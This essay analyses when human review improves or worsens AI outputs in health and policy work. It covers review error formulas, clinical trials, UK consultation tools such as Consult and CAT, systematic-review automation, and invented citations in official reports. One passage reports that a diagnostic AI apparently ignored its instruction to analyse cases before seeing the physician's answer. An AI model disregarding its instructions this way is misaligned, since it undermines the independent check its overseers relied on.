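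Agents make it much cheaper for an official to keep running analyses until one gives the answer they want. One run of 100 models took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Checking is also affordable, since the whole set of immigration analyses cost about $100. The m-value still depends on which agents, beliefs and instructions produced the comparison set. Rebuilding the set with another company's model gave the same verdict on 93% of the human reports, which is reassuring for this one question.

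To review the work fully, a ministry's reviewers would therefore need more than the finished report. They would also need a record of every analysis the agent tried, or the means to run the alternatives themselves.

### What the experiments leave open about health policy

The physicians in Pakistan received errors in half of their cases, and the people classifying images received them in one of every six. A good current model might make a serious mistake in one summary out of fifty. If Bainbridge was right that people stop paying attention when little goes wrong, officials would catch a smaller share of these rare errors than the experiments suggest.

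The age of the models matters less than it might seem because researchers wrote the errors shown to physicians. Those trials tested the physicians more than the software. But newer models may make mistakes that are harder to spot than planted ones. Officials who have seen a model perform well for a year may also trust it more than the physicians trusted ChatGPT-4o.

Policy officials also have advantages that the participants lacked. They often have days or weeks to review a document, and can ask a virologist about the vaccine or call a hospital about its nurses. Several people usually read an important document, though each may assume someone else has checked it.

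Policy analysts also face pressures that a survey can't easily reproduce. The Greek teachers risked nothing by giving a poor grade, whereas an analyst who challenges the minister's favourite option may suffer for it. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Only 13 people took part in that stage, but their answers suggest that some reviewers who see a problem will keep quiet about it. An experiment that counts only corrections would treat those reviewers as having missed the error.

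Researchers could bring these experiments closer to policy work by giving analysts a realistic evidence summary that misreports a vaccine's effect as 60% instead of 40%. They could also remove a good option from a list of policy options and count how many analysts ask for it. They could not use these methods to test value judgements.

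## When an expert's review improves on the model alone

An epidemiologist who corrects six mistakes in an evidence summary and introduces twenty has done harm, however good the six corrections were.

Three numbers decide whether a review helps or harms. Let *p* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed, *p*(1 − *c*), plus the ones the reviewer introduced, (1 − *p*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

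*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

An expert's review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they make wrong. This requires *pc* to be greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 factual claims in a health ministry's AI-written evidence summaries, corrects 60% of the errors and introduces errors into 2% of the correct claims.

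| | Model wrong 5% of the time | Model wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors corrected | 30 | 6 |
| Correct claims spoiled | 19 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | about 24 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but a better model leaves fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct claims that the reviewer could make wrong. The break-even error rate is *f*/(*c* + *f*), or about 3.2% here. Below that rate, this reviewer introduces more errors than they correct.

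A correction rate of 60% may also be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If *c* is 30%, the break-even rate rises to about 6%, and review would increase the errors in the first column from 50 to 54.

A ministry would have trouble noticing any of this. In the second column, the reviewer makes about 26 changes, which would all look like corrections in the log, though 20 of them were mistakes. Missed errors don't appear in the log. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that if the number of outputs grows while reviewers' time does not, reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, so *c* falls as the ministry comes to depend on it more.

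### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts all errors equally. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer introduces about 3.3 errors for each one corrected, so review is still worthwhile if the corrected errors are more than 3.3 times as harmful as the new ones. They could easily be, since correcting the vaccine's effect from 60% to 40% changes which flu option comes first, while introducing a wrong publication date has no effect. But a reviewer might also change a correct 40% to the 60% they remember from earlier winters.

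Reviewers can also concentrate on doubtful outputs. Suppose the model is wrong on 10 of the 1,000 claims and marks 100 as uncertain, including 8 of the 10 errors. A reviewer who checks only those 100 corrects about 5 errors and introduces about 2, leaving roughly 7. If the same reviewer checked all 1,000 claims, 24 errors would remain. If the model marked 100 claims at random, they would contain about one error, and the reviewer would introduce slightly more errors than they corrected.

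In an experiment described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often a person using the AI outperformed both the AI alone and their own unaided judgement.

Concentrating on flagged cases can remove a second chance to catch errors. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of American food-benefit payments, flagged cases skipped the ordinary check, so nobody else would find an error that the reviewer failed to fix.

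Review also takes time, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates when it saves more time than it takes. If a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, and an error that gets through causes ten hours of later work, checking saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that a model is below that rate, a ministry would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. If an error causes a hundred hours of work, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, and the ministry needs about 3,600 error-free drafts. Lijo's calculation assumes that checking never spoils a correct draft, so the real thresholds are probably somewhat higher.

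### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Managers often respond to weak review by adding a second reviewer. Suppose two people with the same rates as before separately check the 1,000 claims that contain 50 errors, and they make independent mistakes. If the ministry changes a claim whenever either reviewer objects, they catch 84% of the errors but wrongly change nearly 4% of the correct claims. That leaves 46 errors, more than the 39 with one reviewer. If the ministry changes a claim only when both object, they catch 36% of the errors but wrongly change almost no correct claims, which leaves 32 errors. Acting on either reviewer's objection suits abstract screening better, because wrongly keeping an abstract only adds some reading time.

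If the second reviewer always makes the same judgements as the first, both rules leave 39 errors and the ministry has paid for a second review that adds no information. Real pairs of reviewers fall somewhere between identical and independent judgements, because some cases are hard for everybody.

The reviewer and the model can also miss the same errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast screening, where the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI. In the flu ministry, if a much-cited early study overstated the vaccine's effect, the model and the virologist may both have learned the wrong figure from it. The virologist's *c* would then be close to zero for the most important number in the summary, even if it was high for the rest.

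Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, describe this limit mathematically. They use the correlation between two decision-makers' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. Above a certain correlation, no rule for choosing between the two answers based on each decision-maker's confidence can be more accurate than the better decision-maker alone. In their example, two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time cannot gain from such a rule if their errors have a correlation of 0.80, but could gain at 0.40.

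The exact threshold is less trustworthy than the general result. The simple formula applies only when both members of a pair are right about half the time. It also gives more accurate pairs a higher threshold, although according to the paper's explanation they need less correlated errors. The proof also excludes discussion that produces a new answer. For example, a virologist and a statistician who disagree over whether a figure is 60% or 40% may discuss it and find that the right figure for people over 65 is 30%.

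A second AI reviewer probably adds less variety of criticism than a second person. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature's family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Replacing one human with one AI hardly reduced the variety of criticisms. Overlap is not always a fault, since two reviewers may agree because they are both right. But the AI checkers of clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* were poor at noticing omissions, and adding more votes did not solve the problem.

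### People and AI compared with the better of the two

Few experiments report *c* and *f* directly, but many compare people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.39.

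Whether adding a person to an AI improved or worsened performance depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination was 0.54 worse than the AI alone. A ministry may not know in advance which of the two is better.

The type of task mattered too. The combination was 0.27 worse than the better of the two when people chose from fixed options, but 0.19 better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the results came from open-ended tasks, and the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

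Two experiments in the collection show how much the benefit of review depends on the reviewer's skill at the task. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have replaced at least 5% of its correct answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a health economist might improve a model's cost calculations but introduce errors into its virology.

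The same three researchers found the loss again in a much larger collection of experiments with generative AI. Most of the earlier experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to expect newer systems to do better.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The 0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. The agents could have misread some papers. A second AI from another company checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes, though Vaccaro,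 Almaatouq and Malone's own checks were small.

In the new collection, AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two were about equally good at creative tasks. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. These comparisons are exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

Human review can improve some decisions even when it makes results worse on average. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order after seeing advice from a language model that had used a conventional optimisation program. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, a person using the program or the model using the program. Ordering flu vaccine is a fairly similar problem.

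### Physicians with a better model beside them

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians scored 76% with it and 74% without it. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps, so the scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses. They earned nothing for boxes they left blank and had an hour for up to six cases, so some of the model's lead may reflect thoroughness. The researchers had also refined the model's prompt, while the physicians had to write their own. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that models should diagnose without oversight, partly because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each case.

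The physicians also had to think to ask the model, whereas a reviewer starts with its finished answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to review in *From Tool to Teammate*. They gave 70 physicians a customised GPT-4 that analysed each case and listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician. Physicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% if they answered first, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results and 90% according to its abstract. Working with the AI in this way closed most of the gap between it and the physicians but didn't put them ahead.

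That trial also found that an AI can pick up a person's blind spots. The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't. A ministry that shows its model the analyst's draft and then asks for an independent opinion may have the same problem.

Physicians also gained from AI in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of treatment decisions. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, and they took about two minutes longer per case.

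Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, give the clearest view of what happens to a model's correct answers when physicians review them. They asked 97 physicians, mostly kidney specialists, for their three most likely diagnoses in difficult written cases. Without AI, physicians' lists included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time. This rose to 57.5% in a second group, who could revise their initial answers after seeing GPT-5's suggestion. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

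In 178 cases, the physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The physician switched to a correct answer in 85 of them and stayed wrong in the other 93. In another 69 cases, the physician's first answer was right and GPT-5's was wrong, and the physician switched to a wrong answer in only one. These physicians ended up with far more wrong answers by rejecting correct suggestions than by accepting wrong ones, although experiments with planted errors give reason to worry about people trusting AI too readily.

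GPT-5 was wrong 22.9% of the time, and the physicians who saw its answers were wrong 42.5% of the time. Even if they corrected none of its errors, they must have rejected about a quarter of its correct answers to reach that error rate. That is far above the 2% in the ministry example. However, the physicians were defending their own answers, which probably makes people more stubborn, and nobody had asked them to review GPT-5's.

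In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had an AI interview actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and write a note with a diagnosis and a plan. Experienced physicians then edited the note and decided whether to send the advice. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in about 4 scenarios, made them worse in 13 and made no difference in the rest.

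The experienced physicians also edited notes by less experienced doctors, and by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who or what had written them. Their edits improved the diagnoses in 12 of the 60 scenarios for the doctors' notes and in 10 for the notes by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Dislike of machines can't explain the difference, since the physicians didn't know which notes were the AI's. A simple explanation, based on the formula, is that the AI's diagnoses were better to begin with, so there was less to correct. But the way of working was new to the physicians, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

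The Kenyan clinic trial reversed the roles, with an AI checking clinicians' work and the clinicians deciding how to respond to its warnings. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had experts examine 1,000 of the most serious warnings. The experts rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest. The experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. This may be one reason the tool did not clearly reduce treatment failures, though the results are also consistent with a modest benefit.

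These trials come from medicine, and even there the evidence is limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten suitable studies up to June 2025. Combined scores for diagnosis and treatment rose by about 5 points with AI, but the likely result in a new setting ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

### Policy options with no agreed answer

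Calculating *p* requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is already difficult in medicine. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, two graders scored each case and discussed large differences. Their agreement before discussion was 0.66, where 1 is complete agreement. In the follow-up by Everett and colleagues, only the final diagnosis had a correct answer fixed in advance, and the rest of the scoring relied on the graders' opinion.

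The formula applies to some parts of the document on the flu ministry's five options. The ministry can compare a sample of the factual claims with their sources and count the errors, then do the same with the reviewer's changes. Not every error matters, though. The evening clinics stay ahead of the care-home antivirals as long as the vaccine prevents more than 50% of admissions among the people it reaches, because at 50% both cost 12,000 euros per admission prevented. A reviewer who changes the estimate from 60% to 57% doesn't affect the ranking, even if the change is correct, and might have spent the time better finding out whether 45% is plausible.

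The ministry can't calculate *p* for the ranking itself, because the ranking depends on value judgments. If an official moves the antivirals to first place because they think admissions from care homes should count for more, the ministry can't class the change as a correction or a mistake without assuming that either the official or the model had the right values.

The experiments therefore can't show whether a model or an official should choose between the clinics and the antivirals. Arguments from values and legitimate authority support giving that choice to an official, but they don't justify letting the official rewrite the vaccine figures from memory. A ministry could ask officials to give a source for every factual change and still let them reorder the options freely. Asking for sources would probably lower *f*.

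Adding an option is much less risky than changing a fact. If the experienced nurse proposes home care for patients who are ill but stable, the five existing options remain on the list, and the ministry loses only the time spent assessing a sixth. Proposing an option is also closer to the creative tasks, where people working with AI did relatively well, than to checking a finished answer.

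## What happened when officials and analysts checked AI work

In experiments on human review, researchers choose the cases and often write the errors themselves. Evidence from real policy work is less controlled, but the British government has published detailed evaluations of the software it uses to read replies to public consultations, including consultations on cosmetic procedures and disability benefits. Several research teams have also measured what happens when people check AI's work on systematic reviews.

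### How Consult sorts replies

Consult, the British government's tool for grouping replies by theme, first proposes a list of themes based on the replies to a question. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include freedom of choice, food labelling and cheaper healthy food. The tool then labels each reply with the themes it mentions. Officials see how often each theme came up and can open the replies counted under it.

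Officials edit the list of themes before Consult uses it, by merging, splitting, rewording or adding themes. Once Consult has ticked the themes, they can open a reply and change any ticks they disagree with. Checking the ticks is easier than checking the list, because the reply and the list are on the same screen. To notice that the list lacks a theme, an official has to know what is in thousands of replies, and the government hopes to avoid having officials read them all.

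### The Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which was about regulating procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation received 2,207 responses by February 2025, and officials read every one, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six officials divided the checking between them, with one reviewer for each response. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) then compared Consult's original ticks with the officials' final ones.

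They measured agreement with the F1 score, here based on precision, the share of Consult's ticks that the official kept, and recall, the share of the official's final ticks that Consult had already made:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a woman tells the flu ministry that the evening clinics are too far away, that the bus costs too much, and that she can't leave her mother alone. Consult ticks "distance" and "cost", and an official adds "caring duties". Precision is 1 because the official kept both ticks, and recall is 2/3 because Consult found two of the three themes. F1 is therefore 0.8. It would be the same if Consult had missed "cost" instead of "caring duties", because F1 weights all themes equally, even if only one would have changed the policy.

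Consult's average F1 was 0.76, and the officials left its themes unchanged for 60% of the replies. In an earlier test, two human reviewers had an F1 of 0.81 with each other and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time, so the officials disagreed with Consult not much more than the reviewers disagreed with each other.

When the officials did make changes, they mostly added themes, with 1,671 additions and 763 removals. The changes also clustered around particular themes. On one question, one theme accounted for 84 of the 148 removals and another for 70 of the 216 additions, so the two swapped places at the top of the ranking.

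Makinson and colleagues describe the effect on the rankings as negligible, since the average theme moved by about one place or less. That seems fair for most themes, but on four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places. On one question, the review changed which theme ranked first, so it would have changed what a minister saw as the public's main concern.

The official spent a median of 23 seconds on each reply. Replies that took between 20 and 30 seconds averaged 48 words. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, reading one would take 12 seconds, leaving roughly 8 to 18 seconds to compare it with a list of 10 to 18 themes. That is enough time to notice a wrong tick, but probably not to consider every empty box. However, the official added 1,671 ticks, so they were not approving everything without reading.

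The largest disagreement concerned replies that didn't fit the list of themes. Consult used "Other", the label for reasons that no theme covered, 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. Officials also used "Other" for generally negative comments, and sometimes when they had overlooked a theme already on the list, so some of the 793 don't indicate a missing theme. But in about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No reason given".

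The officials later rechecked many of these replies and often judged that themes on Consult's original long list had covered them. Consult and the officials had lost those themes when they shortened the list. The officials concluded that they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less, and they advised other departments to do so.

This is only thin evidence that human review made the output worse. It consists of the impressions of about five people, and nobody sorted the replies with the unedited list to see whether it worked better. Some of the edits also had a good reason. Consult had put all the groups that discrimination law protects into one theme, and the officials split it up because they needed to know about each group separately, a need that Consult could not have detected from the replies.

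Editing the list of themes was also hard work. At first the officials saw only three example replies for each theme, and later ten. They could not change the list after approving it, so they felt it had to be perfect. Checking the ticks went much faster, but they still hoped not to have to check every reply next time.

### When reviewers see the machine's answer first

The record shows an unchanged reply whether an official agreed with Consult or had stopped paying attention. Officials may also stay close to the first answer they see, as the Greek teachers did when they corrected only part of a wrong grade. The 60% therefore measures how often officials accepted Consult's answer, and they might have given that answer less often if they had started with an empty list.

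This problem also affects a much larger evaluation. In 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the British benefits system, consulted on reforms to health and disability benefits. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the Consult tool, covers 87,738 responses that 125 people reviewed. Two people separately checked Consult's ticks on 17,000 responses, and one person checked each of the other 70,738.

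| Comparison | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 65% | 0.710 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process, because it agreed with the reviewers more than they agreed with each other. DWP used the same comparison to decide whether it could rely on the tool. The UK's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* explains that an AI counts as good quality if people agree with it at least as often as they agree with each other.

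Consult had a built-in advantage in this test because both reviewers started from its ticks. If two people check the same 100 replies and each changes a different 20, each agrees with Consult on 80, but they agree with each other on only 60. Consult would score higher even if all 40 changes corrected mistakes. It would score lower only if more than half of each reviewer's changes matched the other's.

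The two rows of the table also come from different sets of replies, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between the two rounds. In an annex on replies to a campaign website, Consult's score varied widely between rounds. When two people checked each reply, Consult's F1 was 0.46 with one group of reviewers and 0.42 with the other, while the groups scored about 0.48 with each other. In the next round, with one reviewer per reply, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the findings encouraging but doesn't explain the increase, which either a better list of themes or less demanding reviewers could have caused.

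Other results from this evaluation are more reassuring. Reviewers marked only 4.5% of replies as fitting none of the themes, whereas the Scottish officials had added "Other" to 14%. Results were also similar for people who reported a disability or health condition and people who didn't. Reviewers changed Consult's ticks for about 27% of replies in both groups, and almost the same share of replies in each group fitted no theme. This answers part of the patient advocates' worry about losing people's experiences in a summary. But the first group was very broad, so the average could hide poor results for people with a rare condition.

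The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes a test of Consult on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either group when they disagreed. The F1 score is a more useful comparison. It was 0.79 between Consult and one group, 0.82 between Consult and the other, and 0.74 between the two groups.

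The experts checked the results in 22 hours, which would be less than two seconds per response if they had read them all. At the Scottish officials' speed, they could have checked about 3,400 responses in that time, or 7% of the total.

### People who worked without seeing the AI's answer

Neither the Scottish nor the DWP evaluation reports a comparison with people who sorted replies without seeing Consult's ticks. DSIT's *Consult*, the technology department's public record of the tool, describes an earlier test that comes closer. Two policy advisers each labelled 600 replies, and a senior adviser's labels served as the answer key. Consult matched the key 62% of the time, while the two advisers matched it 70% to 73% of the time. The record does not specify whether the advisers could see Consult's labels, but their task was to identify the themes themselves.

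Consult did worse than both people in this test but seemed to do better than people in the DWP evaluation. It may have improved in the meantime, but the change in method could also explain the difference. The 62% figure is very close to the 60% of replies that the Scottish officials left unchanged. If Consult matches people about that often when they work independently, anchoring cannot have inflated the Scottish figure by much. This is only weak evidence because the consultations were different.

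People also made clerical mistakes that Consult did not. In 29 of the 1,200 replies, the advisers skipped something, put a label in the wrong place or misapplied the instructions.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) provides the clearest comparison. CAT is the department's own, similar tool, and it does the same task for transport. People sorted replies without seeing the tool's answers in the blind tests, and amended its answers in the live pilots.

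| | People worked separately | People amended CAT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 for sorting replies | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Share of people's main themes that CAT also found | 75% | 90% |

The department acknowledges that anchoring may have affected the live results. But the 0.18 gap in F1 does not measure anchoring alone, because the replies were different and the team had improved the tool before some of the pilots. The quality of the human work also differed. Paid online workers helped produce the answers for eight of the eleven blind questions. On the other three, where the department's own researchers did the sorting, CAT's average F1 was 0.82, which closes more than a third of the gap.

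In two small comparisons, of 50 replies each, CAT looked better than trained people only when researchers started from its answers. When two of the department's researchers sorted replies separately, their agreement with each other was 0.77, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete), and CAT's agreement with the human answers was 0.60. On a question from the live pilots, where researchers started from CAT's answers, agreement with CAT was 0.92, compared with 0.75 between two people.

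This could be a coincidence, since there was only one question of each kind. CAT also did slightly better than the online workers in blind tests, agreeing with each worker a little more than the workers agreed with each other. It is probably about as good as an average person at this task, but the evidence that such tools are better than experienced analysts depends heavily on analysts who had already seen the tool's answers.

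### Checking AI's work on research evidence

Errors are easier to count when an analyst extracts data from a trial than when an official sorts opinions, because the correct answer, such as the number of patients, is usually printed in the paper. People also make many errors when extracting data.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) tested otto-SR, a system that can screen studies and extract their data without a person approving each step. It found 96.7% of the eligible studies and correctly rejected 97.9% of the others, while pairs of human reviewers found 81.7% and rejected 98.1%. At these rates, if a search returned 5,000 records and 100 were eligible, otto-SR would miss about 3 eligible studies and the human pair about 18, and each would wrongly keep around 100 irrelevant ones. In data extraction, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and people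 79.7%.

The human pairs' results look surprisingly poor. They missed 18% of the eligible studies, while single screeners missed 13% in the trial that Flemyng and colleagues cite. The material may have been harder, but a team with years of experience might also have done better, since a later conference abstract by Cao describes these reviewers as graduate-level. In addition, the system's own developers ran the test.

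The developers then used otto-SR to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews in two days, work they estimate would take people about twelve work-years. That comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, since Cochrane's authors had already framed the questions and decided which studies would count. The accuracy figures are still impressive, and they weaken the assumption that human decisions are the right standard for judging the machine's. But they don't show whether an experienced reviewer who checked otto-SR's decisions would improve them.

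*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data within six systematic reviews that were already under way. In one arm, Claude extracted the data from each study and a person verified it. In the other, people extracted the data in the traditional way. Adjudicators then judged the differences without knowing which arm an entry came from, so they could not defer to the AI. This design is much better than asking reviewers to amend an AI's output and then counting their changes.

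The AI-assisted extractions were more than 90% accurate and contained somewhat fewer errors than the traditional ones. This supports the usual advice to let AI draft and people verify, at least for extraction, but close to one entry in ten could still be wrong after a person had checked it. The study compared two complete workflows, so it doesn't show how many of Claude's mistakes the checkers corrected. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that classifying errors took subjective judgement and that they had trouble tracking working time consistently. The versions of Claude they used are now more than two years old.

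When a person reviews data extracted by AI, checking takes up most of the time. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model needed about 27 seconds per study. With human review, the total was just under 14 minutes, which was 22 minutes faster than extraction by a person. A model that worked twice as fast would save only another 13 seconds. To save much more time, a team has to check less, and it needs a good estimate of the error rate to know whether that is safe.

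The model's answers matched people's about 91% of the time in one review and 89% in the other. But if those people made as many mistakes as the ones in the otto-SR test, some of the mismatches were human errors.

Health technology assessment bodies such as NICE expect people to keep control of AI-assisted evidence, and consultants who prepare submissions have begun to publish results from their own oversight arrangements. In May 2026, Marwaha, Kaur and three colleagues at Pharmacoevidence, an Indian consultancy, presented *Responsible AI Adoption in HEOR through Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Frameworks* at a conference of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. They report that AI and experts agreed on 95% of screening decisions, 95% of extracted data and 78% of judgements about the quality of studies.

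The order is plausible because copying a number from a paper requires less judgement than deciding whether a trial's design makes its result untrustworthy. The AI tended to be too cautious about the risk of bias, and experts had to correct it. Still, a consultancy has an interest in showing that its methods work, and a conference abstract gives few details about how agreement was measured.

The screening figure is also less informative than it looks, because most records in a search are irrelevant. In the review with 3,966 records and 20 eligible studies, a program that rejected everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.5% of the time but find none of the eligible studies. Marwaha and colleagues sent about 5% of records to an expert, either because the AI's confidence was low or because it disagreed with the human reviewer. This is a sensible way to find mistakes that only one of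 them made, but if the AI confidently rejected an eligible study and the human reviewer rejected it too, no expert would check it.

### Errors that checking did not reveal

In both consultations and systematic reviews, people were best at correcting errors they could see beside the source. The Scottish officials could read a reply, notice that Consult had missed a theme on the list, and tick it. An analyst can compare an extracted number with the paper, and a reviewer can catch an invented reference by trying to look it up. Language models seem especially prone to omissions, which are much harder to find when the missing item is not on the screen.

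*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested several models on extracting data from clinical trials. The extracted data was mostly correct, but the models often left out key information. To find these omissions, a checker has to read the whole paper, which is almost as much work as redoing the extraction. Task-specific prompts raised recall by up to 15%, so improving the instructions may take less work than adding more checks.

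A missing study is harder still to catch. Checking every number from the thirty studies in the ministry's flu summary won't reveal that another study was left out. Human teams miss studies too, so a second search by a machine is worthwhile whether a person or a machine did the first.

A reviewer's chance of noticing a missing theme depends on how many replies they read. The Department for Transport estimates that reading 120 random replies out of 5,000 gives about 95% confidence of seeing all the main themes, if there are fifteen of them and each appears in at least 5% of the replies. Rare themes need a much larger sample. If 40 of the flu ministry's 4,000 replies come from carers who can't leave home in the evening, a random sample of 120 has about a 30% chance of containing none of them. An official would have to read about 290 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and might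 then dismiss it as an unusual case.

CAT is meant to address this by separately listing rare points that could matter to policy. That should help, but officials may still check less carefully when a list looks complete. Reviewers added no main themes in two of the four live pilots. The department attributes its good results there to better models and methods, which may be right. But in the blind tests, where people wrote their own lists, CAT missed a quarter of their themes.

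Elena Broaddus, a health services researcher at the University of Colorado, used AI to find themes in interviews for *AI-Assisted Thematic Analysis in a Quality Improvement Evaluation* (2026). The findings were replicable, but some subtly misrepresented what interviewees meant, and Broaddus warns that they can go wrong "without a lot of close human oversight". Running the AI again would not expose a distortion that it repeats every time, so someone has to check the themes against the interviews.

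The largest omissions may come from the consultation itself. DWP asked how to support people who would lose Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, under a proposed rule, but critics objected that it did not ask whether the rule should exist. Only 14,763 of the 47,983 people who replied answered the department's own questions, according to *Green paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics*, by the campaign site Benefits and Work. Most of the others filled in surveys by outside organisations. The government analysed those surveys separately and reported broad opposition to changing who could get the benefit, a change it had dropped while the consultation was open. If officials had checked only the replies to their own 17 questions, their checks, however accurate, would have covered fewer than a third of the people who replied.

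## Invented sources in official health documents

An official can check in a minute or two whether a cited study exists. Even so, at least three official health documents since May 2025 have cited studies that nobody could find: a US commission's report on children's health, a Canadian province's plan for its health workforce, and the US government's new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. In each case, outsiders found the errors after publication.

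Language models are a likely source of such references because they can produce a plausible title, author and journal without retrieving a paper. But people also make up references, and neither the White House nor HHS has confirmed that AI helped write the American documents.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, led by US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., issued a report on chronic disease in children. The report had 522 footnotes, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*, and Kennedy promoted it as "gold-standard" science.

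A week later, the nonprofit news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the cited sources did not seem to exist. The health report listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a study on anxiety in adolescents. Keyes studies mental health but had not written that paper, according to Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025). A reader who knew the field might have found the reference more convincing than a layperson would, because Keyes was a plausible author.

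The seven made up only 1.3% of the 522 footnotes, so a spot check could easily have missed them all. An official who looked up 50 footnotes at random would have had about a 49% chance of picking none of the seven. NOTUS's reporters spent five days going through the whole list, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*.

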